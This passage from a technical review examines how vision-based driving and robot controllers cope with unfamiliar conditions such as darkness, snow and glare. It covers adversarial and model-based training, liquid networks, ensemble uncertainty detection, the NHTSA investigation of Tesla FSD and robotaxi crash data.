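| Image rotation | 73.3% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 22.3% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| Colour jitter | 61.7% | 69.5% | 93.3% | 31.0% | 38.1% | 69.3% |
| Changed lighting | 94.3% | 95.6% | – | 64.4% | 64.9% | – |

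Worst-case training did best against pixel noise, the disturbance most like the perturbations it trains on. Xie and colleagues' method did best against colour jitter. Their figures for the other models are identical to those Guo and colleagues published, so they may not have run the models side by side, but the differences are large.

Worst-case training made almost no difference under changed lighting, the closest of these tests to nightfall. π0 already succeeded in 94.3% of tasks, so it had little room to improve, but OpenVLA gained only half a percentage point despite having much more.

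Training with random disturbances did not prepare the models for every disturbance either. Xie and colleagues left four types of time-varying image noise out of training and used them as a test. On these, the training changed average success by less than one point for each of three models, and one of the three did slightly worse. On a real arm with colour jitter in its camera images, successes rose from 6 to 12 in 20 trials, while successes on unaltered images fell from 18 to 16. With so few trials, either change could be chance.

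Fei and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training data included moved cameras, at angles only about 5° from those in the test. The data did not vary the arm's starting position, and success with a new starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The data also included changed light, under which success was already 92.7% and rose to 94.9%.

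Adversarial training against one kind of deliberate attack can even fail to protect against another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested VLA models against adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker prints and places in the camera's view. On a real arm, one such patch cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%, and adversarial training against that type of patch raised it to 48.5%. In simulation, OpenVLA with the same defence had a success rate of 60.4% under the attack used in training, but only 2.8% under another attack that disrupts the model's attention. A different defence achieved more than 70% against both.

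## Training on natural variation and detecting unfamiliar conditions

Worst-case training hardly helped robot arms when the lighting changed, perhaps because pixel perturbations don't resemble real changes in lighting. Researchers can still search for the worst case but include more realistic changes, such as adding snow to an image. They then have to think of each condition in advance. That is easy enough for nightfall, but the car remains exposed to any condition they didn't list. Other researchers have tried to avoid listing conditions, either by changing the network's design or by having the car act cautiously when its predictions look unreliable.

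### Replacing the pixel budget with snow

Robey and colleagues keep the min-max objective of adversarial training but change what the attacker controls:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(G(x_i,\delta)),\,y_i\big)$$

G is a model of natural variation that takes an image x and returns the same scene in other conditions. δ is a short list of numbers that sets those conditions, from a dusting of snow to a blizzard. If G(x, δ) = x + δ and the norm of δ is bounded, the formula becomes ordinary adversarial training.

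Nobody can write down G for snow, so Robey and colleagues learned it from two sets of photographs, one with snow and one without. The photographs need no labels, and the two sets don't have to show the same places. MUNIT, an existing image-translation network, learns to separate each picture's content, such as a street sign, from everything else, such as the weather. It can then redraw the content in different weather. In these experiments δ consisted of two to eight numbers, while a pixel attack on one of the driving images consists of 23,040.

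With G fixed, the training program works through the labelled clear-weather images in batches:

1. It draws a random δ for each image and uses G to redraw the batch.
2. It repeats this several times (ten in the snow test) and keeps the draw with the highest total loss.
3. It adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss on those redrawn images and on the originals, leaving the labels unchanged.

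The snow test used pictures of street signs at six levels of severity, from 0 (clear) to 5 (a blizzard). The same photograph appears at every level, so the snow is simulated. Robey and colleagues learned G from unlabelled pictures at levels 0 and 2, trained the classifier on labelled pictures at level 0, and tested it at levels 3 to 5. The variation at test time therefore went beyond anything in training. The comparison networks had an advantage, because they also trained on labelled pictures at level 2. Accuracy at level 5 was:

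| Variation | Standard training | Adversarial training | Model-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |

At level 3, where the snow was only slightly heavier than in the training images, the model-based network beat the one with standard training by just 1.5 points. The designers had to specify snow, but they didn't need examples of the heaviest snow.

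A team with only daytime drives could also learn how images change at night from someone else's photographs. In another test, Robey and colleagues learned how images darken from one collection of traffic signs and used this to train a classifier on a different collection. Accuracy on dark pictures was 73.0%, against 47.6% with standard training and 43.6% with adversarial training.

Two models of variation can also run one after the other. On photographs of house numbers that were both brighter and lower in contrast, this raised accuracy from 13.6% to 49.9%, although no training picture showed both changes together. The gain can still leave a network far from useful, as with photographs that had both altered contrast and fog, where accuracy rose from 8.4% to 23.2%. An autumn model followed by a night model might produce usable images of autumn nights, but nobody seems to have tried this.

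Searching harder for the worst case did not generally help. Robey and colleagues also tried following the gradient with respect to δ, much as I-FGSM does with pixels, but random draws of δ usually gave better results. On one brightness shift, going from one gradient step to five lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 75.6%. They suggest that more steps find more challenging variation, but the search may instead find settings at which the generator produces poor images.

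The method depends on the quality of the generated images. When Robey and colleagues trained classifiers with unfinished versions of a generator, the earliest version produced only noise, and accuracy was about the same as without a generator. Accuracy rose as the images improved. Steering probably requires a more accurate generator than sign recognition does. If the generator shifts a stop sign three pixels to the left, the label is still correct, but if it shifts the edge of the road while adding leaves, the recorded steering no longer fits the image.

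### Steering with degraded images

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (2021), Shen, Zheng and colleagues applied worst-case training to steering without using a learned generator. They used nine simple degradations: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They hoped these would act as building blocks for more complex conditions, such as frost on a lens, which is roughly a mixture of blur, whitening and water drops.

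Amounts of blur and red can't be compared directly, so Shen and colleagues put all nine kinds of image change on a common scale. They measured how far each level of change moved the images in the feature space of a pretrained network, and chose levels at which the effect on steering changed noticeably. Steering was most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise.

In each round of training, the program finds the level of each degradation at which the network currently steers worst. It adds nine sets of images degraded to those levels to the clean images and trains on the mixture. The last stage uses only clean images and stops if overall accuracy begins to fall. Shen and colleagues also gave the network an extra branch that processes the image's spatial frequencies, to help with blur and noise.

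The table shows the average improvement over NVIDIA's original steering network, which was trained without degraded images. The score is the share of the network's steering angles that fall within a tolerance of the human driver's, averaged over six tolerances. AugMix mixes several random alterations of each image. The adversarial training here perturbs the network's internal feature statistics instead of pixels.

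| Training method | Clean images | One degradation | Several together | Kinds not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All degraded images at once | −0.4% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial training | −0.7% | 10.6% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| AugMix | −5.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% | 8.9% |
| Shen and colleagues, no frequency branch | 0.9% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 9.1% |
| Shen and colleagues, full method | 2.1% | 23.9% | 22.1% | 13.8% |

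The last column matters most here because it covers degradations the designers had not named, including simulated snow, fog and frost. The full method did clearly best on these, but without the frequency branch it was barely ahead of AugMix. Most of its lead on unfamiliar degradations therefore came from the design of the network rather than from choosing the worst levels.

Some of the other gains may reflect weak baselines. On clean images from Waymo's driving data, the method improved accuracy by 20.3% and AugMix by 18.3%. Neither method should help that much on clean images unless the original network had learned the task poorly.

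The building blocks also fit some conditions much better than others. Darkening in this scheme moves every pixel's brightness towards near-black by the same fraction, and normalising each image almost exactly cancels that change. Darkening also doesn't produce a headlight beam, and no mixture of blur, tint and distortion puts leaves over the edge of a road. The designers didn't have to name fog, as long as it resembled something on their list.

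Shen and colleagues tested only on recorded images, so their results don't show whether a car would have stayed on the road. Later work, such as Guo and colleagues' robot-arm training in 2025, has tested a similar idea in closed loop.

### Scenes that spoil the path

An alteration to an image can change many pixels without affecting where a robot goes. A smudge in the sky makes no difference to a taxiing aircraft, but a slight blur on the runway's centre line might. In *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022), Agarwal and Chinchali therefore chose scenes by how much they worsened the robot's path.

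Their robot has a neural network that turns an image into waypoints, and a conventional controller that follows them at the lowest cost, counting both effort and deviation from the desired path. An image generator draws the scene from a list of numbers ν. Every part is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change to ν would affect the final cost J. For each training image it looks for a new list ν′ that maximises

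$$J(\nu') - \kappa\,\lVert \nu-\nu'\rVert_2^2$$

The second term keeps the new scene close to the original, and a larger κ keeps it closer. The waypoint network then trains again on the original scenes and the harmful ones. The correct waypoints stay the same if the program has only altered the weather, but a separate planner computes new ones if it has moved an obstacle.

Agarwal and Chinchali trained the aircraft's waypoint network on morning and afternoon images from a flight simulator, then tested it on night images. The program had learned to blur the centre line, much as fog would. At night, the average control cost was 36.2% lower and the waypoint error 89.2% lower than after ordinary augmentation with random contrast, brightness and blur. On daytime images, the method did slightly worse than ordinary augmentation.

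Night was unfamiliar to the waypoint network, but the image generator had trained on night images so that it could draw them, as Agarwal and Chinchali acknowledge. Their designers had therefore identified the shift and collected pictures of it, as Robey and colleagues had. The comparison also doesn't include a network trained on random scenes from the same generator. Random draws usually beat gradient search in Robey and colleagues' experiments, so access to night images may explain much of the gain, and the search for scenes that the network handles badly may explain less.

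Realistic scenes have since become easier to build. By 2024, researchers could turn a few hundred phone photographs of a room into a simulator using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of small coloured blobs. But such a model reproduces the room as it looked in the photographs and handles changing conditions poorly, so researchers still need pictures of autumn.

### Liquid networks on drones

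Liquid networks need no list of shifts, because any extra robustness is supposed to come from the network's design. They are small recurrent networks, which means that they carry an internal state from one frame to the next. A standard recurrent network, such as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), updates its state in fixed steps. In a liquid network, the state changes continuously, at a speed that depends on the input. The review by Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025), *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, gives the basic rule as

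$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\Big(\frac{1}{\tau} + f(x,I)\Big)\,x + f(x,I)\,A$$

where x is the state, I the input, f a small neural network, τ a base time constant and A a learned constant. Old information fades over a time of about 1/(1/τ + f). With τ = 1 second, that is one second when f = 0 and 0.2 seconds when f = 4, so the network can hold on to a steady view and still react quickly to a sudden change. A faster version, called CfC, replaces the differential equation with an approximate formula for its solution.

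Nothing in the equation separates core features from spurious ones, so the case for robustness in new surroundings rests on experiments. The best known are the drone flights of Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. Their networks learned from a human pilot to fly towards an object in a wood, using only camera images. The drone then started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. It had to come within two metres and keep the chair in the centre of the picture for ten seconds. Each network made 40 flights in each of four places:

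| Network | Training wood | Another part of the wood | Campus lawn | Brick patio with other chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The training images covered summer, autumn and winter, so these flights tested new scenery, not a new season. CfC handled the new scenery well, and its lead over the LSTM on the lawn and the patio is too large to be explained by luck in individual flights. In a further test in the training wood, CfC reached the chair from 20 metres, twice the usual distance, in nine of ten attempts, while the LSTM never did.

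Chahine and colleagues go too far in concluding that only liquid networks achieve this level of robustness. On the lawn, the LSTM did slightly better than NCP, the other liquid network. Three of the four baselines were also weak under training conditions. One reached the chair in only 7.5% of flights in its own training wood, so its results elsewhere can't show much about the effect of new surroundings. All the baselines were small networks, chosen partly because larger ones would not run on the drone, and none used the foundation-model features that made a large difference in VISTA.

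Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*. They trained networks entirely in a simulated copy of an indoor flight room, built from 430 phone photographs. The drone had to approach a coloured target, then turn left if the target was red and right if it was blue. The researchers then tested each network on a real drone, with 40 flights in the same room and 40 on a campus lawn. On the lawn, the liquid network succeeded in 50% of flights and the LSTM in none.

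The LSTM had already failed in most flights indoors, though, so it had little left to lose:

| Network | Interval between training images | First target, simulated room | Real room | Real lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Varied | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| Liquid | Fixed, 3 per second | 79% | 55% | – |
| LSTM | Fixed, 3 per second | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

The liquid network that flew outdoors had also trained on images at varying intervals, but the LSTM had not. Quach and colleagues say that an LSTM can't handle irregular intervals, although it can be given the elapsed time as an extra input. It is fairer to compare the liquid network and the LSTM that were both trained at three images per second. They did about equally well in simulation, but the liquid network succeeded more than four times as often in the real room. This is evidence for the liquid design, but the LSTM was about 25 times as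 large and may have fitted the simulated images too closely, and neither network was flown outdoors. Quach and colleagues also write that large shifts still require randomised training scenes, so the design doesn't replace varied data.

In Robohub's *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London, called the performance in the 2023 flights remarkable, but added the condition that other experiments confirm the results. The comparisons published since then don't settle the matter for controllers that use cameras. Zong and colleagues favour liquid networks, but their case studies use motion capture, artificial waves and hospital records. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) also reports an advantage in robustness, again outside robot control.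 *LiquidMPPI* (2026) compares two liquid designs with an LSTM and another recurrent network on drones. But those networks use a drone's recent motion and commands to predict how it will move, so they receive no information about changes in the scenery.

### Noticing that conditions are unfamiliar

A controller that can't drive in an unfamiliar place may still be safe if the system detects the problem in time. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, did this with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same kind of driving data. Each network k assigns a probability $q_k(y \mid x)$ to a path y in scene x, according to how likely an expert driver would be to take it. The networks should give similar answers in familiar scenes, where the data constrain them all. In unfamiliar ones they may differ,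 and the variance of their scores serves as a warning:

$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

Ben-David and colleagues' bound includes a related quantity, the disagreement between pairs of classifiers in a new domain. An ensemble measures disagreement while the robot is driving, without needing labels or anyone to identify the domain.

The scores can also guide the choice of path. Suppose three networks give path A the log-probabilities −1, −1 and −7, and path B −4, −3 and −4. Ranking the paths by average score selects A (−3 against −3.7). But one network gives A a very low score, and the variance is 8 for A and only 0.2 for B. A more cautious planner ranks the paths by their lowest score and selects B. Filos and colleagues tried both rules, and in their simulated drives they also added a term that favours paths towards the destination.

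The networks were trained in one town in the CARLA simulator, then tested on kinds of road that the town didn't have. The table shows the share of trips completed without an infraction, with 40 to 70 trips per row.

| Unfamiliar road | Single network | Ensemble, average score | Ensemble, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hills | 70.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Turns that aren't right angles | 74.3% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
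| Roundabouts | 20.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

The ensemble helped everywhere, although the differences on the turns could be due to chance. It still failed on more than half the trips at roundabouts. Caution only helps if at least one candidate path is good and the networks can identify it. If none of the networks has learned to go round a roundabout, the path they rate safest may still be wrong.

Filos and colleagues also examined the uncertainty four seconds before each of 50 crashes per method. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning sign, but the probability from a single network was not. Their adaptive version hands over to an expert when the variance passes a threshold, records what the expert does, and updates the networks. Success on the hardest roads rose with the number of these demonstrations. This approach resembles the older method of asking an expert about every situation the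 controller reaches, but it consults the expert only when the networks disagree.

In the simulator, the expert was a program that could respond at once. A person would have to look up and take the wheel, and if that took four seconds, a car moving at 15 metres per second would travel 60 metres. A system that checks ten times a second and wrongly raises the alarm in 0.1% of checks would also produce about 36 false alarms an hour. Filos and colleagues set their threshold to miss no more than a chosen share of dangerous cases in validation data, so the threshold depends on which dangers those data contain. Updating the networks requires many demonstrations and can erase what they learned earlier.

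An ensemble can detect autumn conditions that its designers didn't specify, but only if its networks disagree about them. The most worrying failure is when the networks agree and are all wrong. They can disagree where the training data left the correct output open, but networks trained on the same roads can easily learn the same shortcut. If they all steer by the strip of grass or snow beside the asphalt, they may all follow the edge of a leaf pile in autumn, with low variance and therefore no warning. PlanT 2.0's dependence on traffic cones looks like a shortcut of this kind.

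Filos and colleagues changed the shape of the road but not its appearance, and their planner used LiDAR, which works much the same in the dark. Their results therefore don't show whether an ensemble of camera networks trained in summer and winter would detect that an autumn road is unfamiliar. This would be easy to test in VISTA, since the test needs only several copies of a standard controller and a record of how much they disagree before each crash.

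## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

A US investigation of Tesla also focuses mainly on whether a driving system notices bad conditions in time. The company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, began investigating four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian.

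### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine such crashes, with one death and one injury. It then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars. According to Transport Topics, the analysis could provide the basis for seeking a recall. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, and it introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) alleges that this software is defective because it fails to recognise poor visibility and to warn the driver properly. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In each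 of the further crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's answers to its questions, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A last-moment alert is of little use because the driver needs time to react and brake. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres. To stop before a stationary obstacle, the driver therefore needs the warning at least 109 metres away, or 3.6 seconds before the car would hit it, and a driver who has stopped paying attention needs it earlier.

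Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the car can't clear. According to a footnote, headlights may clear ordinary darkness and wipers may clear rain, so the investigation isn't about night driving as such. The conditions in the crashes are therefore closer to the saturated and washed-out parts of a night image than to a merely dim road.

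These crashes may have happened because the network was trained on too few images of glare and dust, in which case more of them should help. Or the glare may have completely hidden the vehicle ahead from the camera. More training images would not fix that, so the car would need another sensor, or would have to slow down and alert the driver. NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the detection software's training, validation and test data, which may help show whether the software had too few. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

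More sensitive detection software would warn earlier but also raise more false alarms. NHTSA asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether the software then missed more real cases. It also asked why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers' expectations matter too. NHTSA's letter quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

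Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, but not for the one about training data. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

A crash rate can't be calculated from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far those cars drove on FSD in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even a full answer wouldn't show how much poor visibility raises the risk.

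The count is probably incomplete as well. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly. NHTSA opened a separate audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automated reporting system receives nothing from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's data link, so some of the worst crashes may be missing from the company's own safety figures.

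The crashes are evidence about how a camera-based system performs in difficult conditions. They can't be counted for or against adversarial training, because NHTSA's documents don't indicate whether Tesla trained FSD against adversarial perturbations.

### Crashes at dawn and dusk

A crash study can cover many more cars than a defect investigation. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) studied 548 crashes in California involving highly automated cars, which are designed to drive themselves within set limits. They matched each crash with five crashes of human-driven cars on the same type of road, at the same place or a similar one within five miles, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. They then looked for features that were more common in one group than the other.

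Dawn and dusk stood out, with an odds ratio of 5.25 and a 95% confidence interval from 2.55 to 10.79. Without the matching and the adjustment for other features, the odds ratio would be

$$\text{OR} = \frac{A_{\text{dusk}}/A_{\text{other}}}{H_{\text{dusk}}/H_{\text{other}}}$$

where A counts the crashes of automated cars, H counts those of human-driven cars, and "dusk" includes dawn. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras and other sensors adapt too slowly to changing light, or that long shadows and reflections confuse them.

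They write that crashes of automated cars occur more frequently than human ones at dawn and dusk, which goes further than their design allows. Every car in the study crashed, so the data contain no uneventful drives with which to work out a risk. Very different situations can produce the same odds ratio, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | Automated cars, crashes per million miles (dusk / other) | Human drivers, crashes per million miles (dusk / other) | Miles at dusk per 100 at other times (automated / human) | Odds ratio |
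|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cars are safer at all times | 5 / 1 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 5 | 5 |
| Automated cars are more dangerous at all times | 100 / 20 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 5 | 5 |
| Dusk makes no difference to either | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 25 / 5 | 5 |

Matching by place and hour should remove some of the difference in mileage, but the hour also largely determines the light. In many matched sets, all six crashes must therefore have happened in the same light, and those sets contribute nothing to the estimate for dusk. Light varies within the other sets mainly because Abdel-Aty and Ding did not match the date. At 6 p.m. in San Francisco it is light in June, dusk in late February and dark in December. If the automated cars crashed in different months from the human drivers, that alone could shift the result.

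The number of relevant crashes is also small. In the supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding give the share of crashes at dawn or dusk as 2.55% for the 548 automated cars (about 14 crashes) and 4.89% for all 35,000 or so human-driven cars. The odds ratio from these raw figures is about 0.5, and matching and adjustment raised it to about 5. There can be good reasons for such a change, since automated cars drove in different places and at different hours from most people. But the summary table doesn't give separate figures for the matched human crashes, so it doesn't show where the tenfold change comes from.

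The 14 crashes at dusk may not all have been failures to see something. Among the rear-end collisions in the wider data, a human driver ran into the automated car 252 times, and the automated car hit the other vehicle 67 times. A person was driving the automated car in 72% of those 67 cases. If even a few of the 14 crashes involved a human driver hitting the automated car from behind, or a person driving the automated car into another vehicle, the explanation based on sensors would be considerably weaker.

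Abdel-Aty and Ding give mileage only by year, so their figures can't be used to calculate separate crash rates for day, dusk and night. For 2022, they list 150 crashes in 5.96 million automated miles, or 25 per million miles. For human drivers in 2019, they list 187,211 crashes in 351 billion miles, or 0.53 per million (the table misprints this as 0.05). They call a direct comparison "not viable". The human figure counts only crashes that killed or injured someone, on every kind of road in the state, whereas two-thirds of the 548 automated crashes injured nobody.

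Full darkness was not among the 11 features the study found significant. About 22% of the crashes involving automated cars happened in the dark on lit roads, compared with 28% of those involving human-driven cars. Only two of the automated cars' crashes happened on unlit roads, perhaps because the cars seldom drove there. Those crashes can't show how a controller without night training would perform on a dark country road, roughly the situation in the simulator. The data also don't include how the driving networks were trained.

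Later work hasn't settled the question of dusk. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, He, Xia and Dai (2025) used California crash reports to study what makes crashes more severe, and data from driverless taxis in China to study what is associated with emergency braking. They list "adverse environments" among the risk factors. But this finding doesn't test the earlier result, because a condition can make crashes more severe without making them more frequent.

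### How robotaxi operators limit what their cars meet

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its operator decides in advance where, when and in what weather it may drive. This makes the cars safer but their crash records harder to interpret. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's matched comparison, the odds ratio for rain was 0.335, which they attribute partly to radar's ability to detect objects more than 150 metres away in rain or fog. The automated cars may also have driven less in the rain. Early test fleets avoided snowy areas, and a company can keep its cars in the depot during a storm. Private owners of cars with driver assistance mostly drive anyway, and the share of crashes that happened in rain was about 14 percentage points higher for their cars than for the automated ones.

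Adding sensors that darkness barely affects, such as LiDAR, reduces the distribution shift. The system that Waymo announced in August 2024 has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars. Unlike a camera-only system, it can lose much of the camera image and still detect a vehicle ahead. But snow and heavy rain also affect LiDAR, and neither LiDAR nor radar can detect the colour of a traffic light.

Operators also enter new conditions in stages. Waymo announced in 2017 that it would take its cars to Michigan to practise on snow and ice, with test drivers on board. This way, an operator collects recordings of the new season while a person can still correct the car's mistakes, and withdraws that person only later. Snow is therefore no longer an unseen condition by the time passengers ride in it. A good first winter with passengers would be evidence for varied data, careful limits and extra sensors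 together, and the crash record wouldn't show how much each had contributed.

These precautions work less well when conditions change without warning. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this, and that a surge of these requests had caused delays.

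The cars had recognised an unusual situation and asked for help, much as Filos and colleagues' adaptive planner does when its networks disagree, but not enough help was available. Suppose each car in a fleet of 500 asks for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes one minute. One person can just about handle the resulting 50 requests an hour. If every car asks once every five minutes, the operator needs 100 people to handle 6,000 requests an hour. Fog or a first snowfall can likewise affect every car in a city at about the same time.
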